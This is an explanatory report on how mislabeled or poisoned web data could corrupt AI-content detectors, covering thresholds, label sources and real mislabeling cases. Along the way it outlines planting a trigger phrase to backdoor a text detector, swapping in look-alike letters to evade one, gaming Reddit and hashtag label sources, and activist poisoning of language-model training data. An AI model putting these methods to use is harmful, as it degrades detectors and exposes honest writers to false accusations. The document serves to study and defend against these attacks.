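# Poisoning AI-Content Detectors with Mislabeled Web Data

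## What are AI-content detectors, and what is a mislabeled training example?

An AI-content detector is a program that takes a text, an image, a video or a sound recording and estimates how likely it is that a generative model made it. Teachers run detectors on essays, and websites run them on reviews and forum posts. Companies that train new models can run detectors on scraped web pages to keep synthetic material (anything made wholly or mainly by a generative model) out of the next training set.

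A detector normally outputs a score and flags an item if the score is above a threshold. Some products use several thresholds. Pangram, a company that sells a text detector, divides scores between 0 and 1 into four bands. According to *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), scores up to 0.25 count as human, scores of 0.75 or higher count as AI, and the two bands in between are grades of "AI-assisted."

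Many detectors get their scores by training. The maker collects a large set of items, each with a label, "real" or "synthetic", and a model learns to predict the label from the item. Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, train a text classifier in the standard way, by minimizing the binary cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here p is the model's estimate of the probability that the text is synthetic, and y is the label, 1 for synthetic and 0 for human-written. Suppose the model gives a human-written essay p = 0.1, which is a good guess. If the label is right (y = 0), the loss is −log 0.9, about 0.11, and training hardly changes the model. If the label is wrong (y = 1), the loss is −log 0.1, about 2.3, and training pushes the model to score this essay, and writing like it, higher. A mislabeled training example is one whose label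 doesn't match how the text was actually produced. The training procedure uses only the label, so it can't correct for the error, and a wrong label produces a larger loss the better the model's guess was.

Even when every label is correct, a detector can learn any feature that separates the two labels, whether or not it has anything to do with authorship. Emi (2025), in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, describes an early attempt at Pangram to train on Wikipedia articles. The human-written articles in the downloaded dataset had oddly formatted name pronunciations, and the model learned to look for that formatting. It did very well on held-out articles from the same dataset but badly on articles that staff had collected by hand.

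### Two error rates and a threshold

A detector can go wrong in two ways, and Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, write both down as probabilities that depend on the threshold τ. With s for the score:

- false positive rate = Pr[s ≥ τ | the item is human-written]
- false negative rate = Pr[s < τ | the item is synthetic]

The true positive rate, the share of synthetic items that the detector catches, is one minus the false negative rate. Raising the threshold τ lowers the false positive rate but generally lets more synthetic items through.

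Detector makers care most about the first rate. To see why, suppose that 500 of 10,000 essays (5%) are synthetic, the other 9,500 are human-written, and the detector catches 90% of the synthetic ones.

| False positive rate | Synthetic essays caught | Human essays flagged | Share of all flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 450 | 95 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 450 | 9 or 10 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 450 | about 1 | 0.2% |

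A rate of 1% sounds good, yet about one accusation in six falls on an innocent student. The rarer cheating is, the worse this gets. If only 0.5% of the essays were synthetic, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 100 honest essays and 45 synthetic ones, so most of its flags would be wrong. (The table flatters the stricter settings a little, since in practice a higher threshold would also catch fewer synthetic essays.)

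Emi also argues that false alarms do more harm than misses in the classroom, unlike in cancer screening. A missed case of cheating does limited harm, while a false accusation hurts the student and damages trust between student and teacher. Some makers therefore train their detectors to favor avoiding false accusations. Pangram penalizes its model much more heavily for misclassifying a human document than for misclassifying an AI one. Because training relies on labels to tell the two apart, the heavier penalty would also apply when the model correctly identifies a synthetic text that was mislabeled as human.

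Detector makers now aim for very low false positive rates. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024), Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues argue for comparing detectors at a rate of 0.01%, the smallest they could measure reliably with their computing resources. Pangram reports a rate of 0.0041% for its latest model, or about one document in 24,000, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026). That figure comes from the company's own benchmarks, but an outside check found a similarly low rate. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), the same model flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period.

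False positive rates this low are hard to measure when some labels are wrong. If one in a thousand texts labeled human in a test set were synthetic, a perfect detector would appear to have a false positive rate of 0.1%, many times the rate Pangram reports.

How does a maker hit such a target? *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) describes a simple rule that uses human-written texts only:

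1. Score m human-written texts and sort the scores from low to high.
2. Pick a target false positive rate α, and let k be α × m, rounded down.
3. Flag any new text that scores above the (m − k)-th score in the list.

At most k of the calibration texts then lie above the threshold. *NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) calibrates on 3,000 human documents at a target of 0.1%. By the rule above, k = 3, so the threshold is the fourth-highest human score. The target holds only for texts like the ones in the pool. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) points out that a threshold with a 1% false positive rate on passages of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) can have a very different rate on passages of 20.

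### Detectors without training labels

Some detectors are training-free (or "zero-shot"). They measure a statistical property of the item that tends to differ between real and synthetic material.

Binoculars, a method by Hans and colleagues for detecting machine-written text, starts from perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Machine-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing, so low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote it. Perplexity alone fails when the prompt is odd. When asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, GPT-4 produced a text full of words that rarely occur together, and its perplexity was well above the average for human writing. Binoculars corrects for this by using two closely related language models. It divides the perplexity of the text under one model by the "cross-perplexity", which is how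 surprising the second model's predictions are to the first at each point in the text. The ratio measures how surprising the words are compared with what a machine would have written in the same place, and a low ratio indicates synthetic text. The capybara text scored 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly flagged it.

Such a detector has no training labels to poison, but someone still has to choose its threshold. Hans and colleagues chose theirs by maximizing accuracy on labeled datasets with equal numbers of human and machine texts. A few wrong labels would probably move a threshold chosen this way very little, since each one counts as a single error among many.

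The stricter rule, which allows only a tiny share of human texts above the line, is much more fragile. Suppose that ten of the same 3,000 human documents, a third of one percent, are really synthetic texts under the wrong label, and that the detector is otherwise perfect and scores every synthetic text above every human one. The ten mislabeled texts then get the ten highest scores, and the line is set at the fourth-highest. If they are typical synthetic texts, the detector will on average miss about 64% of all synthetic texts, because they score below that line. This is a worst case in one respect, since the detector's maker might well spot the problem by reading the ten highest-scoring documents in the pool.

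Training-free image detectors have a similar dependence. *Effective Synthetic Image Detection via Noise Residual Clustering* (Yan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that extracts the faint noise pattern a camera leaves in a photograph and sorts images into two clusters. To identify the real cluster, the method needs ten photographs known to be real, and it uses their average as that cluster's fixed center. Replacing one of the ten with a synthetic image would shift the center by a tenth of the distance between the two images. However, ten photographs are easier to check than a training set of millions.

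Makers still have a reason to train their detectors. Sandhan and colleagues found that trained detectors clearly beat training-free ones on the kind of text they had trained on, though they lost much of their accuracy on other kinds of text. Epoch AI, a research group that tested three commercial detectors in June 2026, reports that Pangram and Originality.ai describe their products as trained classifiers, while GPTZero relies on how predictable the wording is and how much that varies through the text. Cui and colleagues combine the two approaches by adding a small trained component to the Binoculars score.

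### Noise, flipping, poisoning and backdoors

Real-as-AI mislabeling labels real content "synthetic" and, if it has any effect, teaches a detector to flag real work. AI-as-real mislabeling labels synthetic content "real" and teaches the detector to let synthetic work pass.

Label noise means wrong labels in a dataset, whatever their cause. It can arise without any intent to harm a detector. For example, a forum moderator might mistake a vivid photograph of a real sunset for AI art and file it under that label, which a scraper then collects along with the photograph.

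Data poisoning means deliberately changing training data in order to change what a model learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, defines it by the attacker's control over part of the training data, whether by inserting items or modifying them. In label flipping, the simplest form, the attacker changes only the labels. Illustrators who tag their own hand-drawn pictures as AI-generated, hoping that a detector company will scrape them, are flipping labels, and they don't need to know anything about the detector. According to the taxonomy, however, an attacker may have to flip the labels on a large share of the training set to degrade a model's overall performance.

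Poisoning can also work when every label is correct. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates attacks that change labels, attacks that change the items but keep their labels, and attacks that change both. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes an old example of the second kind, in which an attacker sends spam stuffed with words that are common in legitimate email. The spam filter's owner correctly labels the messages as spam, so the filter learns to associate those words with spam and begins to block legitimate mail. Such false positives are the errors that makers of AI detectors most want to avoid.

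A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a classifier give a chosen answer when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In the first demonstration, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The resulting classifier worked normally on images without the patch and assigned the chosen class to images with it. To backdoor a text detector, an attacker might plant synthetic articles that all contain the same rare phrase and carry the label "human-written". Anyone could then add the phrase to a synthetic text to try to get it past the detector. The mechanism resembles Pangram's accident with name pronunciations, except that in a backdoor attack someone chooses the feature on purpose.

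Whether a mislabeled example is noise or poisoning depends on intent, which can't be determined from the example alone. If an artist tags a picture "AI" as a joke, the training data is identical to what it would be if someone had added the same tag to sabotage a detector. The pattern across many examples can differ, however. Wrong labels from accidents and jokes tend to be scattered, though not evenly, while an attacker can concentrate them on one kind of item or one trigger.

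### Evasion, and tools such as Nightshade

Poisoning happens before or during a detector's training, whereas evasion happens afterward, when someone disguises a particular item to get it past the unchanged detector. One way to do this is to replace some Latin letters with look-alikes from the Cyrillic or Greek alphabet. A reader won't notice the change, but the language models inside the detector receive a very different string. In tests by Cui and colleagues, Binoculars caught 75.5% of unedited synthetic documents and 4.2% of those with swapped letters.

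Evasion and poisoning need different repairs and harm different people. Cui and colleagues undid much of the letter trick by converting the characters back before scoring, which brought the catch rate to 56.3% without retraining. Poisoning damages the detector's parameters, so its owner has to find the bad data or train again without it. Poisoning can also change the verdicts on everyone's items, including those of human writers who have never heard of the attack, while evasion only gets the evader's own items through. A backdoor attack involves both, since the attacker must plant the trigger in the training data and later put it in the item to disguise.

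Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, often comes up in the same discussions. It lets artists make barely visible changes to the pixels of their pictures so that an image generator trained on them learns wrong associations, such as linking the word "dog" to pictures of cats. This is data poisoning, but it targets the generator, and it changes the picture without misrepresenting who made it. Goldblum and colleagues describe two similar tools, Fawkes and LowKey, which alter photographs of faces to defeat facial recognition. They also report that Fawkes later proved ineffective against real-world systems, so a tool that works against a research model may not work against a deployed one.

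### Who can change which labels, how many, and to what effect

Whether mislabeled web data can corrupt a detector depends on the attacker's access to the training data, the direction and concentration of the wrong labels, and the poisoning rate. Goldblum and colleagues note that outsiders can place corrupted data on the web and wait for scrapers to collect it. This reaches only labels that come from the web, and detector makers also have labels of their own. For example, a company knows that text it generated itself is synthetic, whatever anybody posts. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that an attacker controls or has mislabeled. Fifty false tags are a poisoning rate of 5% in a dataset of 1,000 pictures and 0.005% in a dataset of a million.

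The effect needs the most care because accuracy, the usual measure, can hide it. Vassilev and colleagues observe that attacks which degrade a model everywhere are usually easy to notice in standard performance metrics. But suppose poisoning raises a detector's false positive rate from 0.01% to 0.5% and changes nothing else. On a test set that is half human and half synthetic, accuracy falls by only about a quarter of a percentage point, yet false flags among the 9,500 honest essays in the earlier example rise from one to about 47.

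The detector's maker may also notice the change and reset the threshold using clean human texts. This returns the overall false positive rate to its target, but the detector then misses more synthetic items. Measuring the effect of wrong labels therefore requires checking both the false positive and false negative rates at the threshold the detector uses, and doing so separately for the kinds of content that were mislabeled.

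## Who mislabels real and synthetic content online, and why?

Most wrong labels on the web are not meant to mislead detectors. Some people call real videos AI-generated for fun. Platforms attach AI labels automatically and sometimes get them wrong. Viewers accuse artists of using AI for work drawn entirely by hand, and people who post synthetic clips often don't say how they made them. Activists also try to spoil AI training data, but their stated targets are chatbots and other generative models.

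### Real videos posted as AI

In May 2025 Google released Veo 3, a model that generates short videos with sound, and TikTok users soon began passing off real clips as its output. The Decoder's *TikTok users pretend to be AI videos* describes how the indie band Kongos posted a clip of a live performance and labeled it AI-generated. The rapper GameBoi Pat did the same with an older song. Other users acted out "prompts" or joked that AI had made them gamble or drink. "Real or Veo" quizzes also became popular.

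A viewer who knows the band gets the joke, but a program that collects videos by their captions would label the concert synthetic. The quizzes are harder to label, since a caption that mentions Veo doesn't indicate which answer is correct. The motive seems to have been amusement and, for musicians with old recordings, some free promotion.

A false watermark would be harder to dismiss as a joke. Sora, OpenAI's video generator, put a visible logo on its clips, and anyone could paste that logo onto a real video, either as a prank or to make the public think the footage is fake. The Sora clip described below instead lost its logo as people copied it.

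### Labels that platforms attach

Platforms have mislabeled real work unintentionally. In early 2024 Meta announced that it would label AI-generated images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It relied at first on metadata, hidden information in an image file where editing and generating programs can record that they used AI. Photographers then found "Made with AI" on ordinary pictures. One of them, former White House photographer Pete Souza, suspected the cause was a change in how Adobe's software saved JPEG files (heise online, *Meta labels real photos as AI-generated*).

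In a July 2024 update quoted in PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024), Meta acknowledged that small edits with AI retouching tools had been enough to trigger its "Made with AI" label. Meta renamed the label "AI info" and let people click on it for details. The vaguer name is fairer to photographers but less useful as a training label, because it can now cover both a fully generated picture and a photograph with a blemish removed.

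Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that during 29 days of October 2024, users saw its AI label on over 360 million items on Facebook and over 330 million on Instagram. Meta doesn't report what share of these labels were wrong, but if it were one in a thousand, the two platforms would have shown about 690,000 mislabeled items in those 29 days.

Pinterest says that, besides checking metadata, it runs classifiers to spot AI images that have no obvious markers. It admits that these systems aren't perfect and lets users appeal. 404 Media's *Pinterest Is Drowning in a Sea of AI Slop and Auto-Moderation* reports that the artist Min Zakuga found the "AI modified" label on work that was 10 to 13 years old, from before modern image generators existed. Another artist, who sells illustrations as 100% hand-drawn, had won three appeals, each taking one or two days, but Pinterest labeled the next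 new picture too. Because these labels are a detector's guesses, a new detector trained on them would copy some of the old one's mistakes.

A label can also mislead readers about a picture even when it correctly identifies the tool used. On 28 November 2026 the US congressman Ro Khanna posted a photograph of himself watching football with his father. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's verification tool found SynthID, an invisible watermark that OpenAI's image tools embed, in the file. Khanna explained the next day that he had used AI to blur some family photos in the room, and he posted the original with those photos blocked out. The tool found no watermark in that version. The first image isn't a purely real photograph, because it passed through an image generator, and such tools can redraw more than the user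 asked for. But it shows a real scene, so labeling it wholly synthetic would be more wrong than right.

### Viewers who see AI everywhere

Comic artist David Revoy has collected dozens of comments from Reddit, YouTube, Instagram and Facebook that call his pictures AI-generated or ask whether they are. Revoy (2026), in *When online commenters 'detect' my art as AI*, writes that the comments keep coming although he makes everything by hand and shares time-lapse recordings of the work. He also says that image generators trained on more than 20 years of his art without his consent. If so, some of the resemblance to AI images that commenters notice could be real, because the generators learned from his drawings.

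Complaints from artists can't show how often viewers are wrong, since nobody posts about being judged correctly. r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community where people submit pictures and videos and others decide whether they are real, provides a better measure. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) studied about a year of its activity. Some posts are tagged [GUESS], meaning the poster already knows the answer and wants to test the others. The poster isn't allowed to reveal the answer in the thread. After 12 hours, a bot publishes a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the comments lean toward "AI" and privately asks the poster for the true answer. Commenters therefore write without seeing the score or the answer.

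Elmas counted a score above 0.5 as "AI" and compared the result with the poster's answer. Of 898 [GUESS] posts, 285 had both a score and an answer.

| | Crowd said AI | Crowd said real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic posts | 95 | 24 | 119 |
| Real posts | 55 | 111 | 166 |
| Total | 150 | 135 | 285 |

The crowd was right on 72.3% of the posts. Elmas compares this with the 62% that Roca and colleagues measured in a large online guessing game with no discussion. The crowd's verdicts would still make poor training labels, especially the AI ones. Of the 150 posts the crowd called AI, 55 (37%) were real, while 24 of the 135 it called real (18%) were synthetic.

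Both figures probably overstate the error on everyday content. People pick hard examples for [GUESS] posts, and a real photograph that looks fake is an especially good one. Only about 37% of posters gave the bot an answer, and the study's labels depend on those answers being honest.

The odds that the crowd would call a real post AI rose by about 16% a month, a trend that Elmas found unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007). That would be a roughly sixfold rise over a year, although the estimate is rough because it comes from 166 real posts. The crowd also seems to have become better at catching synthetic posts over the same period (p = 0.056), so overall accuracy did not fall significantly, although Elmas writes in the introduction that it declined. Scores rose at similar rates for real and synthetic posts, as if the crowd were steadily lowering its threshold for calling a post AI. Elmas can't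 tell whether better generators, changing habits or a different mix of posts caused the drift. A dataset labeled by this crowd in 2026 would contain more real posts mislabeled as AI than one it labeled in 2025.

The comments give some idea of which real items get mislabeled as AI. Elmas used a group of language models, checked against human annotators, to sort 10,745 comments that gave reasons for their verdicts. About 70% pointed to something visible or audible, such as odd hands or a strange background, and only 4% traced the item to its source. About two thirds of the comments that cited anatomy or visual glitches concluded "AI", compared with 11% of those that cited film grain, noise or wear. So a real photograph that looks too smooth or has an odd composition is probably more likely to be mislabeled than a grainy one. This is an inference from the reasons people gave, and a count of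 the misjudged pictures might show something else.

Taking the majority verdict of a few people doesn't reliably help. On 20 posts with exactly three reasoned verdicts, the majority was right only nine times, and nine of its 11 mistakes were real posts called AI. On the 27 posts with four or more verdicts, it was right 85% of the time. These samples are small, but the first result makes sense if individual commenters lean the same way, because voting cancels independent errors but not a shared bias.

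### Synthetic content that passes for real

Synthetic items often lose the signs that they are synthetic as people copy them. They rarely come with an explicit claim that they are real. Full Fact's *Video of Ukrainian flag on Statue of Liberty is fake* describes a clip that had the hashtags #aivideo and #sora and a visible Sora watermark on TikTok. Versions on X were zoomed in, which cropped out the watermark. A video of a ship vanishing under a huge wave had a similar history. According to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows A Ship Swamped By A Massive Wave* (2026), copies labeled as AI-generated had been online since at least March 2026, but the clip still needed a fact check in October after it appeared in a post on X.

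A missing watermark is weak evidence that a clip is real. Cropping is the crudest way to remove one, and Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025) quotes Jeremy Carrasco, a video creator who debunks fakes, on removal tools that work almost perfectly on simple videos. The article adds that videos from the more powerful Sora 2 Pro had no watermark to begin with. According to Roboin Blog's *OpenAI removes watermarks from Sora-generated videos* (2025), users reported around 11 October 2025 that OpenAI had stopped putting the logo on some Sora 2 videos, without an official announcement at the time.

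Some viewers overlook a watermark even when there is one. In June 2025, a clip spread that appeared to show a TV reporter watching a motorcyclist fall into a flooded pothole in Mexico City. Annie Lab's *AI video made with Google model confused internet users* (2025) reports that people took it for real news although the Veo logo was visible in the corner.

Some people also deceive deliberately. During a July 2025 rumor about incinerators at a Florida detention center, a TikTok account posted a realistic synthetic speaker repeating a real creator's words, according to Michigan Public's *This TikTok video is fake* (2025). The words were a person's but the face and delivery were synthetic, so even an honest poster would have trouble labeling the whole video "real" or "synthetic." Fake social media profiles with AI-generated portraits are another example, and Elmas cites work by Yang, Singh and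 Menczer on how common they are.

Much of the rest is done for money. Heise online describes Facebook pages and groups that consist almost entirely of unlabeled synthetic pictures, such as photorealistic tiny houses with impossible staircases. Some of these pages are used for scams, and others to get clicks and advertising revenue. Their owners gain nothing by admitting how they made the pictures. An unlabeled picture may be counted as "real", depending on how a dataset's builder treats items without a label.

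### Protesters and their targets

People who object to AI have begun to poison training data openly. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, describes a growing effort to make future models less useful by feeding them bad information. Members of the Reddit forum r/poisonai invent false facts for AI systems to repeat. One of their favorites was that Vice President J.D. Vance had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, reports that DuckDuckGo's AI-generated search results later said that both Vance and President Trump had died of rabies. The search tool had combined several sources badly, so the posts probably affected its answer by appearing in search results, not by changing any model's training. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a group it calls r/poison,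 apparently r/poisonai, has 46,000 followers.

Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026, does aim at training. It gives website owners links to hide in their pages that lead automated scrapers to an almost endless supply of corrupted data. An insider told *The Register* that the data is computer code with logic errors and other bugs, meant to damage language models that learn from it. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, relays the same insider's claim that the project's members work for major US AI companies. Their website cites Geoffrey Hinton's view that machine intelligence threatens humanity. At least one outside developer has adopted the idea in *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plugin for forum software that adds the hidden links to every page shown to visitors who aren't logged in. By default, the plugin also includes instructions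 for crawlers to avoid the poisoned content, so only crawlers that ignore them should collect it.

None of this is aimed at AI-content detectors, and it would do them little accidental damage. A detector learns whether a person or an AI wrote a text, so a false claim about rabies still counts as human writing if a person wrote it. The exception would be poison written by a generative model. If activists used a chatbot to write some of their forum posts, and a detector company scraped those posts as examples of human writing, they would become AI-as-real examples.

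The illustrators in the previous section who tag their own drawings as AI to mislead a detector company were hypothetical. In the real cases above, Souza, Revoy and the Pinterest users are trying to remove the AI label, and the seller of hand-drawn illustrations told 404 Media that it undermines the brand. Opponents of AI art also have some reason to want detectors that work, since Pinterest users complain about feeds full of synthetic pictures. A campaign against detectors seems more likely to come from people who get in trouble because of detectors, or who profit from synthetic content that passes as real.

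### Number, direction and resemblance

The stories above are much better evidence that each kind of mislabeling happens than of how common it is. The poisoning rate can also differ greatly between datasets scraped from the same website. Google reported that people generated millions of Veo 3 videos within a few days, according to The Decoder. If a scraper used hashtags to collect a million genuine Veo clips and 10,000 real clips labeled as Veo for a joke, about 1% of its "synthetic" examples would be wrong. If it collected only clips of bands on stage, the jokes could make up a much larger share.

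Labeling errors in opposite directions don't cancel out when they affect different kinds of content. A detector trained on hand-drawn pictures falsely labeled as AI and cropped Sora clips labeled as real could learn both to flag illustrators' work as AI-generated and to miss synthetic footage of dramatic news.

The mislabeled items also tend to have something in common, which matters because similar wrong examples reinforce one another in training.

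| Source of the wrong labels | Direction | Motive or cause | What the items probably share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 jokes | Real-as-AI | Fun, promotion | Many are musical performances, with similar captions |
| Meta's 2024 labels | Real-as-AI | Metadata from editing software | Retouched photographs |
| Pinterest's labels | Real-as-AI | Classifier errors | Drawings and other artwork |
| Crowd verdicts | Mostly real-as-AI | Mistaken suspicion | A smooth or odd appearance |
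| Clips that lose their AI label | AI-as-real | Attention, deceit, careless copying | Dramatic scenes from a few popular generators |

Documented cases support only the direction and, in most rows, the cause. The last column is an interpretation of a few examples of each kind, and checking it would require a sample of items whose true origin is known independently of their labels.

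## Where do detectors get their labels, and which can outsiders change?

A false hashtag or a cropped watermark can affect a detector only if the developer takes labels from places where people post such things. Developers have several other ways to label items as real or synthetic, and they often use one for a dataset's synthetic half and another for its real half. The sources below are ordered roughly from hardest to easiest to tamper with.

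### Synthetic items the developer makes

The safest label for a synthetic item is the developer's own record of generating it. Pangram generates the synthetic half of its training data itself. For each human-written document, a language model writes a "synthetic mirror" on the same topic and of about the same length (Emi and Spero, 2024, *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*). The prompt for a review gives the star rating, business name and word count. For an essay, the model first suggests a title for the student's essay, then writes a new essay under that title. Because the two halves match in subject and length, the detector can't use either to tell them apart.

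Nobody outside the company can change these labels, but the company can get some wrong. Some mirror prompts include an opening excerpt from the human document, and models sometimes repeat the prompt back, so human writing gets labeled "synthetic". Emi, Spero and Masrour (2025), in *Pangram at GenAI Detection Task 3*, describe a filter that discards an output if at least half of it matches the prompt, so an output with 40% copied from the human document would pass. They don't report how many such texts remain.

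Developers look beyond the images they generate themselves because those differ from what people post. Images on social media have usually been cropped, compressed and edited, and some come from models that are expensive or closed to researchers. In *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection*, Pantsios, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) generated 5,439 images with 19 recent models and used them, along with a small sample of older training data, to update an existing detector. Accuracy on new images from the same models rose from 72% to 91%, but it fell by one to four percentage points on three of four test sets meant to resemble images found online.

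### Items older than the generators

Detector builders usually rely on dates to label items as real. A text published before language models could write passable prose almost certainly has a human author. Emi and Spero started from about 28 million documents, more than half of them reviews, and used only datasets from 2021 or earlier so that little AI text would be mislabeled as human.

Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, use a different cutoff. They count social media posts from before 2019 as human, because OpenAI had not yet released its early text generator GPT-2. When a detector wrongly flags one of these posts as AI-generated, they add it to the detector's training data as a human example. This makes a clean cutoff more important, because any synthetic text in the old posts would be among the most likely to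 be flagged and added as human.

*SlopShape* (2026) uses a later cutoff, the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, for the 2,250 company blog posts it labels human-written. Three quarters of the posts date from 2020 to 2022. OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to businesses in 2020, and startups soon sold copywriting tools built on it, so a few of these posts may well be AI-generated.

The best evidence that an earlier cutoff would keep out nearly all AI text is the control check in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, in which Pangram 4 flagged only two of 20,100 pages from old web crawls. An open detector had flagged 1,593 others, and Pangram found no AI writing in any part of them. If one control page in a thousand had been AI-written, the sample would have contained about 20 such pages. But the check isn't fully independent, because Pangram has trained on old web text labeled "human" and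 may have learned to classify similar pages as human.

To get a synthetic text past a date cutoff, an outsider has to make it look older than the cutoff. This is easy if the dataset's builder relies on the date printed on the page, which the site's owner can edit, but very hard if the builder uses a copy that someone else saved at the time. *SlopShape* takes its posts from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old versions of web pages, and a company can't add a new post to a snapshot from 2019.

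The drawback of a cutoff is that the human examples get older every year. Developers can't simply move the date forward, as *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) illustrates with paper abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Nobody knows which of these abstracts were written with help from AI, so the study doesn't count the ones a detector flags as confirmed false positives. It also leaves open whether people's own prose now scores higher because newer AI tools have shaped it. A developer who worries about this will want recent human writing, and will need a reason other than its date to believe that a person wrote it.

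### Fact-check verdicts

Professional fact-checkers look into where an image came from, so their verdicts are probably the most careful labels available for recent pictures on the web. Pantsios and colleagues built a dataset called WildFC from them, almost without human labor:

1. The researchers searched fact-checking databases for articles about AI-generated content and retrieved 3,841.
2. A language model discarded the articles that didn't refer to AI-generated images, leaving 1,539, and wrote a description of each such image in the rest.
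3. Scraping tools downloaded 10,387 candidate images from these articles.
4. A second model, which handles both pictures and text, scored how well each candidate matched the descriptions from its article. Candidates whose best score was at least 0.8 stayed in.
5. An image-comparison program added further candidates from the same article if they closely resembled one that had already qualified.

This left 2,884 images. The researchers labeled 300 of them by hand and found a precision of 91.95%, so about 8% of the sample were not AI-generated. Given the sample size, the true share for the whole set could plausibly be between 5% and 11%, or roughly 140 to 320 images.

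Pantsios and colleagues trace most of the errors to articles where the fact-checker couldn't reach a verdict and articles about a real picture reused to illustrate a different event. The congressman's football photograph, a real scene with an AI watermark, would also be a hard case for such a pipeline. The fifth step may add more errors, because fact-checks often show the original photograph beside the altered one, and the two look alike.

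An attacker would have to fool a fact-checker, or get a fact-checker to write about a real picture in terms that lead the language model to mislabel it. Both are hard to do in bulk, but the 8% noise arose without any attacker. Pantsios and colleagues consider the noise limited because training on the dataset raised one detector's average accuracy over nine test sets from 72.5% to 77.8%. The correct labels evidently did more good than the wrong ones did harm, but this result doesn't show how much better a clean version would have done.

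For the real half, the researchers relied on publishers. They collected 213,674 pictures between August and December 2025 from more than 100 news outlets and 25 official social media accounts of news organizations, excluding articles about AI-generated content. Outsiders can't post to these sources, but newsrooms sometimes run synthetic pictures, knowingly or not. The next step could make this worse, because the pipeline matches each synthetic image with the most similar images from the real pool so that the detector has to learn from close pairs. If a news account had posted one of the fakes, even to debunk it, that copy would be a very close match and enter the training set as "real". Pantsios and colleagues give no error rate for the real half.

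### Forums for AI images

Some Reddit communities are for sharing AI-generated pictures, so a dataset's builder can treat everything posted there as synthetic. *Humor, Art, or Misinformation?* (Skoularikis, Papadopoulos et al., 2025) did this for part of S-HArM, a collection of 9,576 images sorted by the poster's intent. About 45% of the images came from Reddit and the rest from X.

They chose only communities with active moderators, who tend to remove off-topic posts. They required an upvote ratio (the share of votes that are positive) above 0.9. They also read 20 random posts from each community and dropped communities with many poor or irrelevant ones.

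Anyone with a Reddit account could plant a real photograph in such a forum, and the upvote rule would be a weak obstacle. People upvote pictures they like, whether a person or an AI made them. A new post also starts with its author's own upvote, so a post that everyone else ignores has a ratio of 100%. A minimum number of votes would exclude such posts, but the Reddit filters that Skoularikis and colleagues list don't include one. The moderators are a better safeguard, at least against pictures that are obviously out of place.

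Skoularikis and colleagues ran a detector called RINE over the finished collection instead of measuring label noise directly, and it flagged 82% of the images as synthetic. The other 18% could be real pictures or synthetic ones that RINE missed. In tests by Pantsios and colleagues, what appears to be the same version of RINE correctly classified about 81.5% of 10,000 real and synthetic images from social media. A flag rate of 82% would therefore be unsurprising even if every label were correct, but it is also compatible with a tenth of them being wrong.

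### Hashtags and account descriptions

Chen and Zou (2023), in *TWIGMA*, collected about 800,000 images from Twitter by hashtag to study what people make with image generators. Others have since trained detectors on the collection, including a version of RINE. Chen and Zou started from tags such as #dalle and #aiart, looked for other tags that appeared alongside them, judged each new one by the first 20 tweets a search returned, and ended with a list of 19 tags.

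A sample of 20 tweets is enough to reject a tag that people mostly use for something else, but it can easily miss a small share of wrong posts. If 5% of the tweets under a tag were mislabeled, the sample would contain none of them 36% of the time, and at 1% it would contain none 82% of the time. The list also includes #generativeart, an older name for pictures that artists make by writing their own programs. Since the collection starts in January 2021, more than a year before the public release of DALL-E 2, some of its early images are probably of that kind. Whether they count as wrong labels depends on what the detector is for.

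Chen and Zou mapped image features and found that TWIGMA as a whole overlapped little with ordinary web images and a lot with a set of images known to come from Stable Diffusion. So the hashtags mostly pick out AI-generated images, but a percent or two of real photographs in the collection wouldn't be visible on such a map.

A builder can also label whole accounts. *Crafting Synthetic Realities* (Peng, Qian and colleagues, 2024) included accounts that described themselves as posting AI images, or that had credited a generator for at least half of their latest 20 pictures. Under the second rule, an account could qualify with ten real photographs among the 20, and everything else it posted would then count as synthetic. The researchers reviewed 4,412 images by eye and removed 77 (1.7%) that were most likely not AI-generated, mainly screenshots and pictures of text. That 1.7% is best treated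 as a minimum for the share of mislabeled images, because fewer than 9% of the remaining photorealistic images had visible AI flaws, and a reviewer usually could not have told a planted photograph from the AI images around it.

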